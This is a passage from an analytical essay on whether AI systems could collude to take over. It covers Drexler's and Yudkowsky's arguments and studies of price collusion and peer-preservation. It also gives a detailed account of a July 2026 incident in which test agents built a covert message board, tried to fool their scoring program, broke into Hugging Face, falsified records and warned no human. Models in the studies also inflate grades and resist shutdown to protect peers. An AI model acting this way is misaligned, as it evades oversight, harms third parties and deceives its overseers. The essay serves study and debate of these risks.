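Philosophers disagree about whether the reasoning is sound. Under causal decision theory, A should consider only what its choice causes. Its choice has no effect on B, so A should inform and take the extra payoff. Under evidential decision theory, A should treat its choice as evidence of what B will do, and stay silent. An AI system might follow either theory or neither, depending on its training. It could also help its copies simply out of a habit of helping, without following any theory.

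Humans still set some of the payoffs. If they raised the reward for mutual informing from 1 to 4, even copies that reason in the second way would inform, because 4 is more than 3. So against copies, rewarding every informer is a better policy than rewarding only the first. It works only while people can offer more than the plot would bring.

Drexler accepts that copies of an AI system might back up each other's deceptive answers, and he advises counting any number of them as a single source of information. He also thinks some of his constraints work on copies. Without a channel between them, they can't act on anything that only one of them has learned, and without a shared clock they can't easily act at the same moment. People can also save a copy's state and rerun it many times with different inputs to see what it would do, so a copy invited to collude has to consider that the invitation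 may be a test.

### Programs that read each other

Copies can cooperate because each knows what the other will do. Two different systems could get the same assurance if each could read the other's code. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) analyzes this possibility using a game in which each player submits a computer program to choose its action, and the programs can read each other before deciding. Tennenholtz took the idea from the mathematician John von Neumann, who observed in the 1940s that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read.

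Consider this program, put in terms of the two suspects: if the other program's text is the same as mine, stay silent; otherwise, inform.

1. Both players hand in this program. The texts match, so both programs stay silent and each player gets 3.
2. Suppose A hands in any other program instead. The texts no longer match, so B's program informs.
3. A can now get 1 at best, by informing as well. Since 1 is less than 3, A has no reason to switch, and neither has B.

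The exact payoffs don't matter as long as c > a > d > b, where a is the payoff when both players cooperate, d when both defect, c for defecting against a cooperator, and b for cooperating with a defector. A player that switches programs gets at most d instead of a. The players meet only once, so they have no later punishment to fear, and they need neither trust nor a common aim.

Tennenholtz extended the result to any number of players and a wide range of games. Each program contains a complete plan, which includes a punishment for any player whose program differs from the rest. The punishment holds that player to its threat point, which is the lowest payoff the others can force on it when it responds as well as it can:

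vᵢ = min (over the others' strategies) of max (over player i's strategies) of player i's payoff

He proved that programs can sustain any achievable outcome that gives every player at least its threat point. In the example above, the threat point is 1, because B can always inform, and A's best response then gives A 1. So both mutual silence, with 3 each, and mutual informing, with 1 each, qualify. The theorem shows that silence can be stable between self-interested programs, but gives no reason to think they would arrive at it.

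Tennenholtz's program is also brittle, because an extra space in one of the two texts would make them differ, and both programs would inform. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) avoided this problem with programs that look for a mathematical proof that the other will cooperate, so two differently written programs can work together. Each program can also simulate the other. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* reports that simulation allows many cooperative outcomes too, but can't match the full range of Tennenholtz's theorem unless the programs share random numbers. An engineer who followed Drexler's list could withhold the shared numbers.

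Present-day AI systems are very different from these simple programs. A language model consists of billions of numbers, and nobody can yet work out from them what it will do in a new situation. A model also usually has no access to another company's model. Each company can inspect its own systems with whatever tools exist, and it has strong commercial reasons to hide them from its rivals' systems. For now, people are better placed to look inside AI systems than the systems are to look inside each other, whereas the argument from program equilibrium depends on the reverse.

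### Agreements that humans can't join

Eliezer Yudkowsky is one of the most pessimistic writers on the risks of advanced AI. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies those risks. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), he considered a world with twenty superintelligences that all want different things. He thinks the natural outcome is that they cooperate with each other and leave humanity out, because they can reason reliably about each other's code and so can tell which promises will hold. Humans can't do this, so they can't make deals with the superintelligences on the same terms.

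Yudkowsky illustrated this with two systems that humans have set against each other. One designs microscopic machines and secretly wants to fill the universe with staples. The other checks the designs and secretly wants paperclips. The designer commits itself to giving half the universe to any checker that lets its designs through. It doesn't have to know about the paperclips, because half a universe is useful for almost any aim. If the checker can verify the commitment, it does better by approving a dangerous design than by reporting it. Yudkowsky said that human-level intelligence would not be enough for this step. He added a version that relies less on abstract reasoning, in which the designer hides plans for a third superintelligence in its design. Only a superhuman checker would notice the plans and see that the new system would split the universe between the designer and the checker.

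Two AI systems with different aims could still both gain from a deal to remove humans. Suppose each system scores 1 if it gets the universe and 0 if it doesn't. If humans stay in control, both score 0. If the systems remove the humans and toss a coin for the universe, each can expect 0.5. A system would be indifferent to the deal only if the other's success were as bad for it as its own success was good. Losing the toss would then score −1, and the deal would be worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0, the same as leaving humans in charge. Yudkowsky doubts that anyone using current training methods could give two systems exactly opposed aims.

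The argument's weak point is that it assigns a value of 0 to leaving humans in charge. That value fits a system that wants the whole universe, but a system that wants a good score on today's task can get nearly everything it wants by doing the task, and half the universe is worth little to it. The argument therefore holds only if AI systems have enormous, open-ended aims and can verify each other's promises. The claim that they have such aims has the least direct evidence of any part of the takeover argument.

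When Drexler republished his argument in 2022, Yudkowsky objected in the comments. He wrote that if twenty entities much smarter than you can all do better by cooperating, it takes some hubris to imagine that you can get them to betray each other, since they may think of something you didn't. Drexler replied that this had no bearing on his proposal, because he had claimed only that some arrangements of AI systems would resist collusion. Examples of arrangements that fail don't refute that claim, he argued, and dismissing every arrangement would require something close to a theorem. In 2019 he had quoted a similar remark by Christiano that the case for inevitable collusion relied on assumptions nobody had yet stated.

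Yudkowsky answered that there would be no proof. The space of possible minds surely contains twenty superintelligences that would betray each other, he said, but people have to work with the ones that present methods can produce. He conceded that people might keep fairly weak systems from cooperating, but asked how anyone would use such systems to stop stronger ones from destroying the world six months later. Drexler proposed using them to plan, test and build physical defences in advance, so that any scheming by stronger systems would have limited effect. Yudkowsky thought it safer to build a single system that thinks only about engineering, because AI systems that spy on each other have to become good at thinking about deception.

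Drexler has the stronger logical argument, because Yudkowsky's confidence about all superintelligences rests on an undemonstrated intuition about what very intelligent systems could do. But knowing that a safe arrangement is possible offers little reassurance if companies build a different one. Yudkowsky's concession about weaker systems is probably more useful to people making decisions now than either man's view of superintelligence. It implies that checks between AI systems can work for a period, so the remaining dispute is about how long that period lasts and whether anyone uses it well.

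### Rival factions

Some writers expect AI systems to fear each other, so their case for safety doesn't depend on the systems being honest with people. *A Dark Forest of ASIs*, a blog post, argues that the world would be safer with many artificial superintelligences than with one. Each system would expect the others to attack if it tried to dominate, so it might avoid gathering conspicuous resources, even if none of them cared about people. *What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do* makes the broader claim that powerful agents with different goals overwhelmingly settle into mutual benefit, avoidance of conflict or indifference, none of which is a catastrophe.

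That claim is about agents that each have power, so it covers humans only while they have enough power to be worth avoiding or trading with, and a takeover would end that. Rivals can also settle their differences by taking from a third party. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, European states that deeply distrusted one another agreed on rules for claiming territory in Africa, and no African state was represented. Their rivalry contributed to a world war thirty years later, but it did not protect the people whose land they had met to discuss.

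A faction of AI systems might still want human allies, at least while AI depends on people for chips and electricity. But people would have good reason to distrust a promise from a partner that grows stronger every month and will soon be able to break it. AI factions would have the same trouble trusting each other, since they would gain strength at different rates. A settlement among them could therefore collapse, but a war between superintelligences would be dangerous for humans.

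The argument from rival factions is much stronger if at least one faction is on the human side. Systems that share human aims have a lasting reason to work with each other and with people, whereas systems with unrelated aims have only a temporary common interest. Ten imperfectly loyal systems might then be safer than one if their faults differ, because the faults would partly cancel out. If companies train their models in similar ways on similar data, the models may share a fault, and the apparent factions would then be closer to one large group of copies.

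### What each side has to assume

Drexler's argument depends on some AI systems preferring to report collusion rather than join it, and on systems deciding independently enough that if one stays silent, the others won't necessarily do the same. It also depends on companies building systems this way and acting on the warnings they get. People can influence all these conditions, for example by using models from different developers, or by training models to report each other and rewarding them when they do.

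Yudkowsky's argument assumes that AI systems will be able to verify each other's commitments and will want more than humans could ever offer them. If both assumptions are correct, weakening one plot would achieve little, because the systems would find another. Both assumptions concern AI far more advanced than any that exists, and experiments on present models cannot settle them.

The argument that copies of the same model would side with each other needs the fewest assumptions. It requires only that the copies share an inclination to keep quiet about each other, not that they can read each other's code, bargain or want control of the universe. Training could produce this inclination by accident, for instance by rewarding teamwork, and companies already run thousands of copies. Before releasing a model, a developer can test for the inclination by showing many copies a staged plot and counting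 how many report it. However, a model that recognises the test may report the staged plot and stay silent about a real one.

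## What AI systems have been seen to do together

Until July 2026, most evidence about AI systems acting together came from situations researchers had staged. Staging lets researchers change one instruction at a time and see what difference it makes, but a model may be responding to the staging itself. The July 2026 incident avoids that problem because it wasn't staged, but researchers can't rerun it with one thing changed.

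### Prices and names

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer tested whether language models would behave like the petrol stations' pricing programs. They put two agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4 in charge of rival companies in a simulated market. In each of 300 rounds, each agent set a price, then saw its own sales and the other's price. The agents couldn't message each other, but each could leave notes for itself. The researchers told them to seek long-run profit and didn't mention collusion.

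Economists compare the outcome of such a market with two prices. At the competitive price, neither company could earn more by changing its own price alone. The monopoly price is what a single owner of both companies would charge. The agents settled well above the competitive price, and small differences in the wording of their instructions affected how far above. Agents told to avoid anything that would undermine profitability charged more than agents reminded that undercutting a competitor usually sells more goods. The first group also expressed more concern about price wars in their notes.

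Language models can collude tacitly too, but the experiment is weak evidence for the takeover argument because the market had only two sellers and each agent was doing what its owner had asked. Collusion gets more open when agents can talk. Agrawal and colleagues found in 2025 that sellers in simulated auctions coordinated their prices more when they could message each other. In early 2026, the company Andon Labs had several models run competing vending machines in a simulation, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 got its competitors to agree to fixed prices. Andon Labs had told it to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, which comes close to asking it to fix prices.

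Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli studied a harmless kind of coordination in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2025). They drew pairs of agents at random from groups of up to 200. Each agent in a pair picked a name from a short list, and both gained points if the names matched and lost points if they didn't. An agent remembered only its own last few rounds and didn't know it belonged to a group. Whole groups still ended up using the same name. An agent that has just matched on a name tends to use it again, so its next partner is more likely to see that name, and a small early lead grows. A minority of agents that stuck to a different name could later get everyone else to switch to it.

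The experiment shows that a large group of language models can settle on a common practice without a leader, a plan or any agent that sees the whole group. The experimenters rewarded matching, so the result isn't evidence that language models are inclined to side with each other.

### Protecting another model

Whether one AI system would inform on another is closer to the central question. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter and colleagues, 2026) tested eight leading models from American and Chinese companies in situations where doing the job properly would get another AI system, the peer, shut down. In one scenario, the model has to grade a peer on a year of financial results. The results show steady losses, so under the company's rules the peer should get a C, which means shutdown. In another, the model helps clear files from a server that is about to close, and the peer's own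 files are among those it should leave behind or delete.

Nobody told the models to protect the peer. They only learned how it had behaved towards them in the past, for example from a company file that scored the relationship 9.5 out of 10 for a cooperative peer, 5.2 for a mixed one and 2.1 for an uncooperative one. All eight models sometimes protected the peer, for instance by raising its grade, stopping its shutdown or moving its files to safety. They protected even uncooperative peers, though less often than cooperative ones. The highest rate in any setting was 99%, but most were lower. The models differed in how they protected the peer as well as how often. According to *From Safety Risk to Design Principle* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to refuse the task openly, calling the shutdown unethical and arguing that the peer deserved an appeal.

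Some models resisted their own shutdown more often when another AI was mentioned. *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* tested four models and found that GPT-4o resisted in 1% of runs when no peer AI was mentioned and 43% when one was. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 2% and 83%.

One objection to these experiments is that the scenarios are contrived. Google DeepMind reported in March 2026 that the self-preservation found in earlier experiments almost vanished when the instructions stopped stressing how important the model's goal was. Dawn Song, who led the peer-preservation research, replied in Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) that her team's prompts never mentioned protecting a peer. Her reply answers the charge that the researchers asked for the behaviour, but they may still have hinted at it. There is little practical reason to put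 a file rating another program as a colleague next to a decision about whether to shut that program down, and a model trained on many stories about loyal robots may recognise the scenario as one of them.

*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication posted on the forum LessWrong, repeated the main experiments on five of the models, with 50 runs per setting. It confirmed that models favour their peers, and cooperative peers more, but it did not confirm the size of these effects. Its rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original ones by more than 20 percentage points, and the original researchers also got different rates when they reran that model in their unchanged set-up. More reasoning increased peer protection in Gemini 3 Flash and reduced it in GPT-5.2. In 99% of the runs in which the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 misbehaved, it noted the conflict with its instructions in its written reasoning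 and justified going ahead, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain its behaviour.

The replicators also replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a bad grade. Across four models, they found no significant difference between the two cases. This suggests that the models are reluctant to harm colleagues of any kind, rather than loyal to AI in particular. That is reassuring about the risk of an AI takeover, but it is still a problem for anyone who wants to use AI systems to check other AI systems, because a model that grades leniently will pass bad work whatever its reason.

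The peer in these experiments takes no action, such as making a request or offering something in return, so the two systems are not coordinating by the definition used here. The experiments measure whether one system will give an honest report that harms another.

### How 1,200 agents found each other

In July 2026, agents coordinated on a large scale without anyone arranging it. OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must break into software through one specified weakness. To prove it has succeeded, the agent brings back a hidden string called a flag. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access.

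Many of the tasks were impossible because the specified weakness doesn't let anyone reach the flag. The test's developers didn't intend this flaw, which affects an estimated 30 to 40% of the programs. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had not been solved by any of its models before the incident. Those 198 tasks, 22% of the total, made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other. Agents that could finish their work had little reason to look for help. Those that couldn't almost never gave up, and some took greater risks the longer they worked.

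By July, AI agents had been finding ways to contact each other for two months. On 12 May, during training, one left a note in a shared software store asking others for a missing file. An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity in late May, but the people who handled the security problems in July didn't know what it meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, and that staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board but let the tests continue. In early July, OpenAI rebuilt the store after an outage, incidentally erasing the board, and then restarted the tests.

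Late on 8 July, an agent concluded that its task was impossible and posted a request for help where other agents would see it. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. METR found that by the end of 13 July, the roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of them ran on an internal research model, and nearly all the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

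The agents were trying to pass the test. Within hours of the first message, they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without breaking into anything, and submitting it would have earned full marks. But some agents had read the research paper that introduced ExploitGym and concluded that the scoring program would also check how they had got the flag, which OpenAI's version did not do. Because of this mistake, the agents broke into another company to learn how the program worked and fool it.

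METR had an AI model label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Ninety-seven wanted information about the scoring program or access to it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts. Only 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels carefully, but the difference is large enough that moderate errors wouldn't reverse it.

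### Leaders and volunteers

The agent that started the board could do only a limited amount of further work before its budget ran out. About ten hours after its first message, an agent with the same task and a much larger budget arrived, and the first agent passed on its notes. The new agent, which called itself PHASEONE (OpenAI has redacted part of the name), became the main organiser. It sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Agents often passed parts of their assignments on to others, and of 30 agents that METR picked at random, 9 had at some point received work that traced back to PHASEONE.

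Agents also developed rules for working together. An agent could post a "hold" to make others wait or a "veto" to stop a plan, and certain agents "owned" certain jobs. The spread of personal mailboxes resembled the naming experiment, except that nobody was rewarding agreement. One agent set up a mailbox on 9 July and never received a message. Another set one up a few hours later, apparently independently, and got a few replies. Later an agent saw a mailbox like that and copied it, and the practice spread. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, 19 agents began signing messages in a way that others could verify.

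This organisation often worked badly. One agent announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it and then went ahead. Some agents overwrote each other's work or complained that others ignored requests to pause. Working together also spread the mistake about the scoring program, because newcomers picked up the belief from the board instead of testing it.

Most surprisingly, some agents risked their own tasks to get information for the others. An agent stops running once it submits its answer, so it can't use anything it learns about the scoring afterwards. Several still arranged for that information to reach the board, at some risk of failing. Others tried experiments that could crash their own runs, and some did crash. The organiser appointed recruiters to find volunteers among agents that were nearly out of budget. When one volunteer stalled, another agent told it that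 its own chance was already gone and that the result would save hundreds.

The agents themselves called this "sacrifice", but many volunteers had little to lose by helping. They already thought they would fail, because they had seen their flag by a forbidden route and expected the scoring program to detect it. The agent that first proposed sending back information about the scoring decided shortly before handing in its own answer that the risks were too high, and removed its own device. On the other hand, METR saw almost no agents bargaining for help and none that seemed to benefit from the others' work without contributing. The agents' helpfulness was real in the sense that it changed what they did, but it was strongest when they had little to lose.

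The attack on Hugging Face began with the same kind of sharing. On 10 July, an agent found working login details for the site left exposed online, and posted them. Early the next morning, it found a way to get private data from Hugging Face's servers. Among the 533 agents that had already been on the board for some hours, the share taking part rose from about 20% to more than 90% that day. Agents split the work into "lanes", and a few directed the rest.

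At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at once, including all the main coordinators. METR doesn't know why, but thinks an outside process probably shut them down. On 13 July, Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents. Over the following days, agents broke into OpenAI's own research systems before staff intervened. Along the way, some agents falsified parts of the record of their own actions, mostly to fool the scoring program and rarely, as far as METR could tell, to deceive people.

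### The few that held back

One agent knew the attack was out of bounds and explained why it carried on anyway: "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." METR found one agent that read about the attack, called it malicious and stayed out. Another kept going but would not restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. A third asked the board for permission to email a researcher and request access to private data. Another agent vetoed the email as an attempt to manipulate a real person, and the first one obeyed. Agents rarely raised such objections on the board, which they also used to share stolen passwords.

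No agent warned a human. METR searched its roughly 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered it. Some thought reporting wasn't their job, and others saw no easy way to report and didn't look for one.

This is the closest anyone has come to measuring how often AI systems inform on each other. If each of 1,200 agents had independently had a 1% chance of telling someone, about 12 would have done so, and the probability of none doing so would have been below 1 in 100,000. Since none did, the true rate for this model in this situation was probably well under 1%. The result can't be generalized to other models, because nearly all the agents were copies of one model. The rate might also have been higher if OpenAI had given the agents an obvious way to raise an alarm, which would be easy to test.

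### How far to trust the account

Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research carried out the investigation over six days at OpenAI's offices. They estimate that they had records of a little over 90% of what the agents did on the board. Many single transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments, so the investigators gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 worth of computing. Copies of that model had taken part in the attack. The investigators didn't catch the model lying, but say they can't rule it out. They did find errors that had gone unnoticed for some time. They also worry that the model picked stories that made the agents look more impressive and better coordinated than they were.

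OpenAI could remove confidential details before publication. METR also admits that the possibility of a harsh report discouraging companies from inviting investigators in affected some judgement calls during editing, though it stands by its conclusions. The agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, how good the company's safeguards were, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

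These limits affect some findings more than others. Claims about what typically motivated the agents depend heavily on which anecdotes an AI model chose, but message counts and the break-in that Hugging Face independently reported do not.

### Drexler's conditions in practice

Drexler listed the conditions under which collusion gets easier, and the July incident met most of them.

| Condition that helps collusion | July 2026 |
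| --- | --- |
| Only a few systems need to take part | Partly: hundreds joined, but single agents made the key discoveries |
| It works even if some stay out | Yes: the agent that declined made no difference |
| Similar histories and aims | Yes: mostly copies of one model, with similar tasks |
| Any system can communicate with any other | Not by design: the agents built the channel themselves |
| Repeated decisions, visible to the others | Yes: several days on a board that all of them could read |
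| They all know that these conditions hold | Mostly: they knew that many others had similar tasks |

The incident therefore fits Drexler's claim that collusion depends on circumstances, but it raises a problem for his assumption that the builder decides which channels exist between systems. OpenAI had decided that there should be none, and the agents communicated anyway. That changed the other conditions too, since agents that can't communicate can't watch each other or learn how many they are. A builder who relies on separating AI systems has to assume that they will look for ways around the separation, at least when they are stuck. METR also notes reports of improvised message boards in incidents involving other companies' agents.

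However, Drexler's strongest safeguards were never in place. No differently trained models were watching the board with instructions to report what they saw. The incident shows what happens when a builder leaves out most of Drexler's safeguards. We can't tell from it whether the full set would have worked.

### A near miss, an accident or a good story

Cotra, one of the three investigators, had the most alarming interpretation, judging the incident to be more than halfway to AI takeover. She compared it with cases from six months earlier, when a single agent typically edited a test or found an answer file. By July, agents were running joint projects that outlasted any one of them, which was a very large change. Her estimate is still an impression, and nobody knows how hard the remaining steps are.

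Other commentators blamed poor precautions, as the newsletter AI as Normal Technology did. In the AI Now Institute's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, said that very basic engineering practice would have been enough. She added that talk of machines with their own intentions suits OpenAI because it shifts the blame and advertises a powerful product. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue?*, blamed the company's sloppiness and pointed out that the software was built to get round restrictions and hack servers. In July, Scientific American asked Alan Woodward whether the system had really run amok, and he said no.

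The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) also calls the incident an accident, but in nearly the opposite sense from Khlaaf. "Normal accident" is the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures that complex systems produce even when people manage them flawlessly. The essay compares the incident to the Morris worm of 1988, a student's experiment that got loose and, though nobody meant any harm, disabled about 6,000 computers, roughly a tenth of the internet. The shock led to the first emergency response team for computer security. On Khlaaf's account, the remedy is to make companies take known precautions. If Perrow's idea applies, some incidents will happen anyway, and people need to get good at responding to them.

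Khlaaf has the stronger argument about the precautions. OpenAI had an alarm eleven days before the July board appeared, and its staff had seen agents misuse the same software store weeks before that. But poor precautions only explain how the agents could reach each other and the internet, not why hundreds of agents with different tasks pooled their work once they could, or why nearly all of them joined an attack that many recognised as wrong. Newport didn't address this, because he wrote before METR's findings came out and described what looked like one system carrying out a plan. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI concluded the failure was one of alignment as much as of security. A company has an interest in how such a failure is classified, but OpenAI admitted to both kinds.

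Other critics think people have read too much into the transcripts. In an essay written with AI help, Venkatesh Rao compares the commentators to Walter Mitty, James Thurber's daydreamer, who drives past a hospital and imagines himself a great surgeon. Something real reminds them of a familiar story, and they then fill in details that nobody observed. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, for example, described the agents as civilisations and likened the one that founded the board to Philip of Macedon. Rao makes the same complaint about people who had always expected an AI takeover and saw each detail as just what they had predicted. The neuroscientist Anil Seth objected to describing the agents as if they felt excitement or frustration. Agents might help each other because copies have some deep reason to cooperate, but also because training rewarded teamwork, or because a board full of requests for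 help prompts them to act like helpful colleagues.

OpenAI trains some agents to work in teams, and believes that this behavior spread to agents that were supposed to work alone. That seems more likely than solidarity among machines, and it fits the replicators' finding that models protect human colleagues too. It isn't reassuring, because companies have good commercial reasons to keep training agents this way.

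Rao doesn't agree with those who call the incident ordinary either. He points out that the agents made the same error as the people interpreting their behavior. They built an elaborate theory about the scoring program from one real clue. The theory was false, but hundreds of capable agents believed it and acted on it, with real consequences for Hugging Face.

### Ability and aims

The events of July support the premise about joint action more than any of the other five premises of the takeover argument. Copies of a current model can find each other without help, divide up work and keep projects going after individual agents stop. They can do this for days despite their own stated objections. Current agents do it clumsily, but the claim that they can't do it at all is no longer tenable.

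The evidence about aims is much weaker. Rao distinguishes agents that make their own plans and organise themselves, as these did, from agents that invent their own final goal, which nobody has shown. Every large project on the board could be traced back to the test. But OpenAI found that as the work went on, some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began collecting access, passwords and information because these might be useful to the group. One remarked that it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary". The takeover argument predicts instrumental goals like these, though the agents were pursuing them for the sake of a test score.

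OpenAI also lists agents' tendency to adopt one another's goals among the causes of the incident. In one case, an agent had decided that it should not do unauthorised damage to Hugging Face and paused. Another agent then posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Rao recounts that the first agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead. If agents adopt goals from each other that easily, a large group wouldn't have to start out with a shared goal of acting against humans, because a few agents with that goal might pass it on to the rest. An experiment could test whether the July agents would have gone along with something much worse than cheating, but OpenAI has deactivated the main model and closed it to researchers.

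## Why some researchers regard the danger as distant

The agents in July could organise an attack, and every large project they took on could be traced to a test score. People who think an AI takeover is distant can accept both facts, and their view is much older than the incident. In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, said he didn't work on keeping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. Nobody had landed on Mars, so he couldn't see how to work productively on overpopulation there.

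Ng was mostly talking about capability, but a person can call the danger distant on four different grounds, which people often run together:

- AI won't have the necessary capabilities for a long time.
- AI systems have no lasting aims of their own.
- Institutions adopt technology slowly, so power passes to machines slowly.
- Failures will come while they are still small, early enough for people to correct them.

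Someone can reject any one of these and still accept the rest. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case for slow adoption and early correction in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute. They accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable indefinitely.

### How far off the capabilities are

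Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has made the best-known case that present methods won't be enough. He argues that a language model, because it learns from text, never acquires a cat's grasp of the physical world and so can't plan well. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that builds AI around models of the physical world. If he is right, more chips and more text won't produce the systems that the takeover argument depends on. That would take a new idea, and nobody can predict when someone will have it. Ng was still saying in 2025 that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most mental work, was overhyped.

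Many researchers think AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough but expect it soon anyway. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports on an October 2026 survey of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews, in which 52% thought AGI would take such a breakthrough. But 22% said that AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years, and 19% expected it in three to five. Those three groups make up 66% of the sample, so at least 18% of the researchers must believe both that AGI takes a breakthrough and that it already exists or is at most five years away.

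Larger surveys give later dates, though the dates keep moving closer. Since 2016 the research group AI Impacts has asked people who publish at leading AI venues when machines will have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than humans. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the answer was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in December 2024. AI Impacts published that latest round in September 2026. When the question was about automating every occupation, the answer was 2098. An occupation is little more than a set of tasks, so the 56-year gap probably doesn't reflect a considered view of the technology, and AI Impacts can't fully explain it. Only about 10% of the people it invited replied. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented too, because those companies now publish less.

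Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events, give dates close to those of AI experts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the institute's panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Without that condition, an expert with the median views would reach a 50% chance of AGI somewhere between 2050 and 2065, when 62.5% of the conditional probability has accumulated (0.5 ÷ 0.8). The forecasts are also about when the panel will agree that AGI exists, which is not quite the same as when it will exist. Readers found an error involving similar wording in the panel's first report, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, and the institute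 corrected it.

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked forecasts of AI progress, including his own, against 18 months of results.

| What people forecast | Forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, who was more optimistic than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
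| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open maths problem | About 2054 (AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
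| Large effects on GDP or employment | Not yet (most forecasters) | Not yet |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd thinks that anyone who expected their promises for the next six months to take six to 18 months would have forecast well.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* looked at predictions for the end of 2025 and found that the median forecast was almost exactly right on FrontierMath (40% against an actual 40.7%) and fairly close on most other tests. The exception was Cybench, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Cybench tests hacking, a skill that matters to people who worry about AI takeover.

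Of the four grounds for calling the danger distant, this one has fared worst, though it still has some support. Present training methods suit maths and programming, where computers can check the answers, and none of Todd's measures concerns physical work such as running a factory or repairing a power line. LeCun's doubts about how AI handles the physical world hold up best for such work.

Some researchers, by contrast, now see the danger as much closer than they once did. In September 2026, Christiano said he saw a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). Two months later, METR reported on how much AI was speeding up AI research. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, recounts in *AI #194* that Christiano then spoke of a material risk of takeover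 within six to twelve months, and that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo made 2027 his baseline for AI rapidly improving itself. Mowshowitz takes the risk seriously but thinks people have shifted their views too far, and he warns against treating 2027 as a deadline. Someone who gives an event a 30% chance this year expects it not to happen, so a year without it would reduce that forecaster's credibility only a little.

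### Whether AI systems have aims that last

Some researchers think a very capable AI system would have no use for power if it had no goals beyond its current task. LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that people expect intelligent machines to seek dominance because intelligence and the drive to dominate go together in social animals like us. Evolution gave us that drive, they said, but AI never had to evolve, so someone would have to build it in. In 2023 Ng tried to get GPT-4 to attack humans. He gave it a command that would supposedly start a nuclear war, asked it to reduce carbon emissions, and told it that humans were the main cause of those emissions. GPT-4 never used the command and instead suggested measures such as a publicity campaign.

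The takeover argument, though, relies on instrumental goals, not a drive for dominance. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, points out that people will give AI systems goals by default. The AI that LeCun himself wants to build, for example, would choose its actions to satisfy objectives its makers had fixed in advance, including safety guardrails. Its aims would be steadier than a chatbot's, and people would be safe from it only if its makers had chosen those objectives well.

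An agent also has to keep its goal for as long as its work takes, and the work is getting longer. The institute's experts expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2030, and its superforecasters expect this by 2028. A goal that lasts eight hours is still very different from a wish to run the world, but a company that wants an agent to manage a product for a year needs it to keep a goal for that long.

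Narayanan and Kapoor are calm for a different reason, which is that they expect agents trained to maximise a single score to be more ineffective than dangerous in the open-ended real world. Researchers who trained game-playing agents this way got absurd results, such as a boat that circled forever hitting the same targets instead of finishing the race. The July agents don't fit their view well, because they also chased a score in an absurd way but still managed to break into another company.

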